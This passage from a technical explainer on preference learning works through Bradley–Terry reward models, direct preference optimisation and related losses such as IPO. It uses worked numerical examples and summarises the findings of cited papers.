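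Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds also multiply. The odds that people prefer C to B are 2.72 to 1, and so are the odds that they prefer B to A, so the odds that they prefer C to A must be 2.72², or 7.39 to 1. This lets developers predict comparisons that nobody has made, but it is a strong assumption about people's preferences.

### The loss and its gradient

To fit the rewards, developers look for the values that make the observed choices most probable. For a comparison in which y_w won and y_l lost, the negative log-likelihood is

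L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

This is the cross-entropy of a prediction about who wins. Its derivatives are

∂L/∂r_w = −σ(r_l − r_w)  and  ∂L/∂r_l = σ(r_l − r_w)

so each comparison pushes the two rewards apart with a force equal to the probability that the model had assigned to the wrong outcome. For a rater who chooses C over A:

| r_C − r_A before the comparison | Loss | Size of each derivative |
|---|---|---|
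| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 then raises r_C by 0.5 and lowers r_A by 0.5, which makes the difference between them 1 and reduces the loss to 0.313.

The rewards stop moving apart because raters sometimes choose A. If a fraction p of them choose C, the average derivative with respect to the gap is σ(r_C − r_A) − p, which is zero when the predicted probability equals p. With p = 0.881 the gap settles at 2. If everyone chose C, the gap would grow without limit, which motivates some of the alternatives to the logistic loss. More generally, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, the estimates are finite only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. At the best fit, each item's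 expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins.

A reward model does not store a separate number for each response. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer, the score head, which turns the model's internal features of a prompt and response into a reward. The gradient for its parameters is

∇L = −σ(r_l − r_w) (∇r_w − ∇r_l)

and because all responses share these parameters, one comparison also changes the rewards of responses that nobody compared.

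### What comparisons determine and what they leave open

The loss contains only the difference r_w − r_l, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. The optimal policy also stays the same. *Ludometrics* (2018), a work on luck in games, removes this ambiguity by requiring all the scores to sum to zero. In the sky example, 0, 1 and 2 would become −1, 0 and 1.

The additive constant can differ between prompts because raters compare answers to the same prompt. Rewards of 5 for an answer about the sky and 3 for an answer about tax law therefore don't show which answer is better. Even for a single prompt, if raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data determine the difference in reward within each pair but not between the pairs. A reward model will still give a difference between the pairs, but that difference will depend on the model's features and its training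 on other prompts.

Comparisons of whole responses also don't determine how much each token contributed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for multi-step tasks, showing that certain ways of moving reward between steps don't change any comparison of complete trajectories.

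The scale of the reward is a more serious problem, because it affects the policy. The derivation above used Gumbel noise of scale 1. With noise of scale τ, the choice probability is σ((u − u′)/τ), as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write it before setting τ to 1. The comparisons reveal only u/τ. Raters who care a lot but judge carelessly produce the same data as raters who care little and judge carefully. Take raters with the same utilities of 0, 1 and 2 but different amounts of noise, and train a policy on the fitted rewards with β = 1:

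| Noise scale τ | P(C ≻ B) | P(C ≻ A) | Fitted rewards | Optimal policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 |

The utilities are the same in every row, but noisier raters produce a policy that stays closer to the reference. In terms of the true utilities, the policy has a KL coefficient of βτ, so a developer who changes the labelling team may have to retune β. GRPO does not depend on the reward's scale, so it would give the same policy in all three rows.

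Noise also makes it possible to infer the size of the gaps in utility. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent comparisons contain less information than noisy ones of the Bradley–Terry kind. A rater who always prefers C to B and B to A could assign A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 2, or of 0, 1 and 100. With noise, the frequency of mistakes shows how close two responses are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. In practice, a rater's mistakes may come more from tiredness or a long text than from a small difference in utility, and the model would treat those mistakes as evidence that the responses are nearly equal.

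### Comparisons as density estimation

So far the reward has been a utility, something a policy should obtain as much of as possible. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret the same model as a probability distribution. They suppose that a rater has an implicit preference distribution p\*(y) over responses and chooses by the Luce choice rule:

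P(y ≻ y′) = p\*(y) / (p\*(y) + p\*(y′))

This is the a/(a + b) formula from the Gumbel derivation, with p\* proportional to e^u. If raters follow this rule, and every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data, the loss is lowest when e^r is proportional to p\*. Fitting a reward model therefore estimates a density. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons of numbers between −10 and 10, a small network trained with the ordinary loss recovered a distribution with two separate peaks.

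The two views agree about the fit but suggest different policies. If p\* describes the ideal output, a developer could normalise e^r and sample from it, with nothing left to maximise. If r is a utility, the best policy without a penalty always gives the top response. The KL-penalised optimum, π\*, is proportional to π_ref multiplied by p\* to the power 1/β:

| Response | Preference distribution p\* | KL-penalised optimum, β = 1 | Highest utility |
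|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.179 | 0 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.292 | 0 |
| C | 0.665 | 0.529 | 1 |

No amount of comparison data can distinguish these views, since they predict the same choices. Which one to use depends on whether a 9% share for a wrong answer is part of what the rater wants or only a result of the rater's mistakes. The utility view seems more natural for factual questions, but variety may be part of a good policy for a request such as "suggest a name for my cat".

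The density view has a problem with text length. There are far more long texts than short ones, so a language model gives each long text a tiny probability. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated rater. Under the Luce rule, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although it had learned to write only long ones. Raising each probability to the power of one over the sentence's length reduced this to 5%. They prove that training can still recover p\* under this rule and a broad family of others, as long as the learner assumes the rule that the rater follows. They say that which rule people follow is an empirical question.

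### When the data do not obey the model

Because odds multiply in the Bradley–Terry model, their logarithms add. Write f(y, y′) for the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′. A reward can reproduce these preferences exactly only if, for every three responses,

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures departures from the model by the average square of this sum, called the triangle-curl. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward exists. It is a property of the preferences, so a larger network cannot reduce it.

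Cyclic preferences break the condition, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too, as they do in Thurstone's model. The probabilities of 0.709 and 0.865 from earlier have log-odds of 0.892 and 1.857, and twice 0.892 is 1.784, so the sum around the triangle differs from zero by 0.07. This difference is small, which fits with the two models giving such similar results, but human preferences may not come as close.

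Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what the fit converges to in such cases. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is proportional to the average, over the pairs in the data, of

KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities)

Training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, giving more weight to the pairs that raters compared more often. If the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the weights make no difference with enough data. Otherwise, the learned reward depends on which pairs the developers chose to collect.

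Suppose that 73.1% of raters prefer C to B and 73.1% prefer B to A, but only 75% prefer C to A, where the model requires 88.1%. With unlimited data the fitted rewards are equally spaced, and their spacing depends on the mix of pairs:

| Pairs in the data | Spacing of the rewards | Predicted P(C ≻ B) | Predicted P(C ≻ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons of C with A | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.72 | 0.673 | 0.808 |
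| C with A ten times as often as each other pair | 0.57 | 0.640 | 0.759 |

The rewards are in the right order in every row, but their scale changes by almost half, which affects the policy in the same way as changing β.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the general result in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could fit them, without changing the closest reward. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was near its target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones, an error that more data would not have removed.

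If, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋, then a Bradley–Terry reward exists and equals log(p₊/p₋). Developers can meet this condition by using separate "good" and "bad" generators, but the reward then measures how clearly a response can be identified as the good generator's work, which may not be quite what people value. The Bradley–Terry model may not hold when one response is an edited version of the other, because the two are then not independent.

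A reward model's loss also depends on its features. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds what perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities would give, into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no reward can reproduce even when the features do distinguish them. In the example above, if the features record only whether an answer is right, B and C must have the same reward, and the predicted probability of choosing C over B is 0.5. Averaged over the three pairs, the embedding loss is then 0.037 and the agreement cost is zero. If the features also record clarity, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the agreement cost rises to 0.009 because no reward can reproduce all three probabilities.

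Dong and colleagues found the same opposite movements on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes and sushi, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A reward model with more features can always ignore the new ones, so its best possible loss cannot be higher than that of the smaller model. Any rise in the total must therefore come from how the rewards were fitted, for example from incomplete training. The results are a good reason to expect diminishing returns from richer features, but a weaker reason to avoid them.

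### How errors reach the policy

The reward model learns from comparisons, usually between responses from the reference policy or a similar model. In the second stage, it scores responses from the policy being trained, and training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

The sky example can be extended with a fourth response, D, which is confident, elaborate nonsense with a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of 0.001. Only about two in every 1,000 comparisons would include D, so a badly wrong reward for it would hardly affect the average loss or the accuracy on held-out pairs. If the reward model gives D a reward of 8 and gets A, B and C exactly right, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives D a probability of 0.52, because 0.001 × e⁸ is 2.98 and the corresponding products for the other three responses total only 2.79. Expected reward according to the reward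 model rises to 4.8, while true expected reward falls to 0.65, slightly below the untrained policy's 0.7.

Pukdee and colleagues offer some evidence on how well reward models carry over to other responses. They trained simple score heads on features from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. They also computed each dataset's connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test responses. The margin is the typical gap between the learned rewards of two responses.

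| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, and the reward models trained on them did worst on general instructions. SHP came second, with the best connectivity but the smallest margin. The comparison covered only four datasets, and another reward model supplied the test labels. The test responses were also fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps moving towards responses the reward model scores highly, so these accuracies probably understate the problem.

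Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes does not necessarily solve this problem. Dong and colleagues analyse a procedure that refits the reward in every round and then reweights each response's probability in proportion to an exponential of its reward. If the features are held fixed, the error they cause grows each round whenever it is concentrated on pairs of highly rewarded responses, because such pairs become more common. A KL penalty would limit this shift, but their procedure does not include one.

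## Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model of two-stage RLHF and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss by combining the exact solution of the penalised objective with the Bradley–Terry model.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximises the penalised objective for a reward r:

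π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This formula gives the policy when the reward is known. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward when the policy is known:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Inserting the expression for r gives

σ(β log [π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log [π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x))

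Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so the two terms containing it cancel. Those were the only terms nobody could compute, and the remaining expression needs just four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy.

Replacing π\* with the policy being trained, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's actual choice, gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

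Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss is the same as the reward model's loss in two-stage RLHF, except that β log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward.

### The implicit reward

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward, written r̂. For the optimal policy in the sky example, with β = 1, it takes these values:

| Response | True reward | Optimal probability ÷ reference probability | Implicit reward |
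|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.358 | −1.03 |
| B | 1 | 0.973 | −0.03 |
| C | 2 | 2.645 | 0.97 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z(x), which is 1.03 here. The differences between responses are still correct, so the policy gives the correct probability that raters choose C over A, σ(2) = 0.881. The sign of an implicit reward shows only whether training has made a response more or less likely. B is a correct answer, but its implicit reward is slightly negative because the optimal policy moves a little probability from B to C.

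Writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) does not restrict which preferences DPO can fit. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the preferences between them, so many reward functions describe the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one of these functions has the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. For that function, π_ref exp(r/β) sums to 1 over the responses to each prompt.

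A trained DPO model can therefore also serve as a reward model, by comparing its probability for a response with the reference policy's. Lambert says people often miss this and think DPO trains a policy without learning a reward.

### The gradient

Write u for the difference r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l). The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of u is β times the difference between the gradients of log π for the two responses. Multiplying these gives

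∇L = −β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

(The derivation in the appendix of the original paper swaps the winner and the loser in places, but its main text has the correct formula.)

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), the probability of the wrong outcome under the current implicit reward. The reward model's gradient has the same weight. At the start, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 5, the weight is below 0.01.

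Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss without this weight. Minimising it raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x). A logarithm has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling as long as the rejected response becomes less likely. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

### One comparison in the running example

Suppose that a rater chooses C over A, and that the policy is still the reference policy. As before, the parameters are three logits, so log π(C) − log π(A) is simply z_C − z_A. With β = 1, the derivative of the loss is −0.5 for z_C, 0.5 for z_A and zero for z_B. A step with a learning rate of 1 raises C's logit by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5:

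| Response | Before | Multiplied by | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | e^(−0.5) = 0.607 | 0.303 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| C | 0.2 | e^(0.5) = 1.649 | 0.330 | 0.353 |

The implicit rewards of C and A now differ by 1, and the loss for this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. The same step would have reduced a separate reward model's loss by the same amount.

B also became more likely, although it wasn't in the comparison, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and A lost more than C gained. If the reference policy had given A a probability of 0.2 and C 0.5, the same comparison would have lowered B from 0.3 to 0.241. Neither result depends on whether B is a good answer. In a real model the responses also share parameters, so a single comparison can affect other responses in ways that are much harder to predict. Even the preferred response often becomes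 less likely during training, while the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

### Comparison with the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods weight each sampled response by its advantage. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and weights each pair by the remaining error in the implicit reward. Both methods adjust log π, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) shows how closely they are related.

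They assume that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution μ, and they use the average win rate of a response, the probability that a rater prefers it to another response drawn from μ. Let s(y) be this win rate minus ½. The gradient of the DPO loss is then proportional to the gradient of

−β E_μ[s(y) log π(y|x)] + ½ E_μ[KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)))]

The KL divergence here compares a fair coin with one whose probability of heads is DPO's predicted probability that y₁ beats y₂. Apart from the factor β, the first term is the REINFORCE loss with s(y) as the advantage and responses drawn from μ instead of the current policy. The second term does not depend on the raters' choices. It is smallest when all the implicit rewards are equal, so it pulls the policy back towards π_ref.

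At the reference policy the second term has no gradient, so the first step depends only on s(y). If μ is the reference policy in the sky example, the weights are:

| Response | Advantage in the policy gradient | s(y) in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | −0.145 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.069 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.260 |

The two columns are almost proportional because σ is close to a straight line when rewards are close together, so the two methods start off in nearly the same direction. The columns are no longer almost proportional when rewards are far apart. If C had a reward of 20, its advantage would be 15.7, but s(C) would be only 0.40, because the probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1.

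The methods differ more after the first step. Policy-gradient training draws new responses from the updated policy and needs a reward for each, while DPO reuses the same pairs unless developers collect new ones for an online version. DPO also needs no baseline, because a constant added to every reward cancels in its loss. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO is less stable partly because it has to learn a value function as a baseline.

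DPO uses the same kind of training program as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but the two methods differ. Supervised fine-tuning does not use the rejected responses, and it raises the probability of a preferred response however likely that response already is.

### When DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, no policy can reproduce their choices exactly, but DPO and two-stage RLHF may still produce the same policy. Without assuming anything about how raters choose, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the best KL-penalised policy for the reward function with the lowest reward-model loss. For example, suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, and that the data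 contain all three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then equal, so both methods return the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry assumption is therefore needed more for the shared policy to be optimal for the raters' true reward than for the two methods to match.

The comparisons must also connect all the responses. If raters compare only A and C, and choose C 88.1% of the time, every policy that makes C 2.96 times as likely as A has the same DPO loss, whether B's probability is 0.01 or 0.99. Gradient steps on the three logits, starting from the reference policy, would give B a probability of 0.292. This is correct only because B's true reward is exactly halfway between those of A and C.

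*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that, with a limited number of labels, connected comparisons do not guarantee a finite fit. However the responses are split into two groups, each group must also have at least one win over the other. Preference datasets for language models usually fall far short of this condition. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one pair of responses with one label, so the rejected response never wins. For any one such prompt, moving the rejected response's probability closer to zero can always lower the DPO loss further, whatever the value of β. A reward model fitted to the same pair has the same problem. In practice the prompts share one set of parameters, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum.

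The policy class, the set of policies the model can represent, must contain π\*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the original derivation assumes a tabular policy, one that can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. They show that DPO still finds the two-stage optimum if some setting of the parameters produces the true reward as its implicit reward. When no setting does, the two methods can produce different policies.

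Two-stage RLHF also requires a reward model that can represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both methods reach the maximum of the penalised objective when the reward model meets this requirement, the policy can represent π\*, and training is exact. Exact training means having unlimited comparisons and minimising every loss completely, including in the reinforcement learning stage. Shi and colleagues add that even then the methods take different paths to the solution and converge at different speeds. Real training runs stop before they converge fully, so developers should not expect the two methods to produce identical models from the same comparisons, β and reference policy.

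### What β and the reference policy do

In the penalised objective, β multiplies the KL divergence. In the DPO loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, the same symbol multiplies the change in the log-odds between two responses. If raters choose C over A 88.1% of the time, the two implicit rewards must differ by 2, so the policy has to multiply the odds of C against A by e^(2/β):

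| β | Change in the odds of C against A | Optimal policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | × 1.49 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 |
| 1 | × 7.39 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0.1 | × 485 million | 0.000000005, 0.00007, 0.9999 |

All three policies predict the raters' choices perfectly and have the same DPO loss, but the policy at β = 5 still produces the wrong answer A more often than C. Wills and colleagues describe DPO as learning contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other one. A policy can score perfectly on this measure and still produce mostly bad responses if the reference policy did.

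The loss measures these changes from the starting odds given by the reference policy. Leaving that policy out would amount to treating every response as equally likely at the start. In the sky example with β = 1, the optimum would become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the same as the rater's preference distribution from the density view. The drawback with a real language model is that a random string of tokens would start with the same probability as a sensible sentence of the same length.

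Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that generated the compared responses as π_ref. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune another model on the preferred responses so that the reference policy resembles the source of the data. The reference probabilities never change, so they can be computed once before training, which Lambert notes can halve peak memory use.

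β also appears in front of the gradient. At β = 0.1, the first step in the example would move the logits of C and A by only 0.05 each instead of 0.5, although the optimum is ten times as far away. With plain gradient steps, a policy trained at a small β might therefore stay close to the reference policy simply because training ended too soon. Optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, rescale the gradient and so remove much of this effect.

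The DPO loss has no separate term for the KL divergence. The KL penalty determines where the optimum is, but does not limit how far the policy moves on the way there. After the single step in the earlier example, the policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.08. A policy that gives B a probability of 0.98, and divides the rest between A and C in the same ratio, has a KL divergence of 1.09. Both policies have a loss of 0.313 for the comparison of C with A, so the loss does not distinguish between them. PPO would penalise the second policy at its next update, because it samples responses from the policy and subtracts the KL penalty from their rewards.

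DPO cannot do the same without sampling, because estimating KL(π‖π_ref) requires responses from the current policy. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which also trains on stored responses, instead adds a forward KL penalty, which can be computed from responses the reference policy has already produced. Tang and colleagues find that losses like DPO restrain the policy only through the responses in the dataset, and that this restraint generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective.

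Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static because the developer sets it through β. This is true of the solution in that β and the data together determine its distance from π_ref. But the same β gives a larger distance when raters agree more strongly, and the developer cannot tell from β how far the policy will be from π_ref after a given number of steps.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

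In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. Because the classifier also served as the true reward, they could measure how much reward each method obtained at a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had no reward-model errors, so its lower reward must have come from how PPO optimised the objective or from its settings. The result also shows that DPO can keep the KL divergence low, even though its loss does not penalise it directly.

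The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original model, while DPO's declined much less. The researchers had hardly tuned β for this task.

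*Direct Preference Optimization* also reports a study in which people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions asked for conciseness but only 47% with simpler instructions, so the apparent winner depended on the instructions. People agreed with one another on 65% of these comparisons and with GPT-4 on 67% to 70%. This makes GPT-4 about as reliable as another human judge, but a lead of a few percentage points in its judgments is weak evidence that one method is better.

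The researchers then gave the same models news articles to summarise, without training them further. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have been expected to help it with new material.

The third task used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and single-turn conversations from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only method that improved on the preferred answers with a reasonable amount of computation, and it did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This task did not include a proper test against PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not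 get it to do better than the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

The experiments established that DPO worked and was much simpler to run, but they are less conclusive about whether it beats a well-tuned PPO. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether DPO also suffers from over-optimisation, since its win rate on the conversations declined slightly late in training.

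Developers adopted DPO after a short delay. Lambert attributes this to the time needed to find suitable data and settings, especially the surprisingly low learning rates it requires. The first popular model to use DPO was Zephyr-β in October 2023. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu 2 and 3 models later used DPO or one of its variants.

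## Replacing the logistic loss with other functions

DPO uses a logistic loss because it assumes that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing this loss with another function leads to a different policy, especially when raters are unanimous or some labels are wrong. Some alternatives also leave out the reference policy.

### A family of losses

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the gap between two log-ratios:

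h = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Predicting the winner of a comparison is a classification problem, and statisticians have many losses for those. Tang and colleagues therefore write the general loss as f(βh), where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. The logistic function gives DPO, a squared function gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and the hinge function, known from support vector machines, gives a form of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They also list losses that no preference method had used, including the last two in this table, where u stands for βh:

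| Loss | f(u) | Slope at u = −5 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | −0.99 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | −12 | −2 | 2 | 8 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | −148 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.007 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | −0.013 | −0.25 | −0.025 | −0.0001 |

Where the slope is negative, a gradient step widens the gap. Every loss does this at the start, when the gap is zero. At a gap of 5 the logistic loss still widens it, though very slowly, the hinge loss has stopped, and the squared loss pulls the policy back. (The Savage loss flattens out at both ends, so it is not really convex. It does fit the wider family in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which requires only that the loss have no more than one valley. That family can also replace the logarithm in h,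 which corresponds to replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence.)

The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF carries over to the entire family. The policy that minimises f(βh) is the best KL-penalised policy for the reward that minimises the same f. A different f therefore means a different implicit reward. Suppose that β is 1 and that raters compare only C and A from the sky example, many times over. Each loss is lowest at a gap that depends on how many of them choose C:

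| Share choosing C | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 88.1% | 2.00 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100% | no finite value | anything from 1 up | 1 |

The logistic loss recovers the log-odds of the choice, and the squared loss recovers the difference between the shares of choices that the two responses receive, such as 0.881 − 0.119. The hinge loss recovers only which response the majority prefers.

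Close to the reference policy, the smooth losses look much more alike. For a small gap,

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βh + ½ f″(0) β²h²

The linear term favours the preferred response, and the quadratic term penalises any change from the reference policy's odds. Tang and colleagues measure the strength of this penalty by the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic one. Early in training, DPO therefore needs a β about twice as large as the squared loss does to keep the policy equally close to the reference. The hinge loss has no quadratic term at zero, so it restrains the policy only once the gap reaches 1/β.

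Tang and colleagues tracked the quadratic term and the KL divergence while training summarisation models. The two rose together at large β, but at small β the quadratic term became a poor guide to the KL divergence once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

### Maximising the average win rate

IPO began with a different objective, and its squared loss follows from that. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider policies that maximise

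E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, Ψ is a function that never decreases, and τ has the same role as β. If Ψ(q) is log(q/(1 − q)) and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ψ converts each probability back into a difference in reward, and the optimum is the same as for two-stage RLHF and DPO. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% then adds 2.31 to Ψ, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that anyone wants this weighting.

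IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. The objective is then the policy's average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. It does not need the Bradley–Terry model, because a response has an average win rate however raters make their choices. The optimal policy has the usual exponential form, with the average win rate p(y ≻ μ) as the reward:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)

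In the sky example, with the comparison responses drawn from the reference policy, A has an average win rate of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.355

The same calculation for B and C gives:

| Response | Average win rate | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.2 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.355 | 0.427 | 0.173 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.569 | 0.317 | 0.303 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.760 | 0.256 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

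At τ = 1, IPO barely changes the policy, and the wrong answer A is still the most likely. Most of the difference from DPO comes from scale. The rewards of A and C differ by 2, but their win rates differ by only 0.405, so the same penalty is about five times as strong relative to the difference in IPO. With τ = 0.2, IPO's optimum is almost the same as DPO's.

The remaining difference is that win rates cannot exceed 1. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, DPO with β = 1 would give C a probability above 0.9999, whereas IPO with τ = 1 would give it 0.291. IPO can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/τ), however strong the preference.

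*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasises that IPO's optimum also depends on μ, even with unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If 90% of the comparison responses are A and the rest are split equally, B's win rate is 0.23 above A's and C's is 0.16 above B's. If 90% are C, these two differences are swapped. DPO's optimum is the same in both cases.

### Deriving the squared loss

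Taking logarithms of π\* for two responses and subtracting removes the normalising constant, as it did for DPO:

h\*(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ

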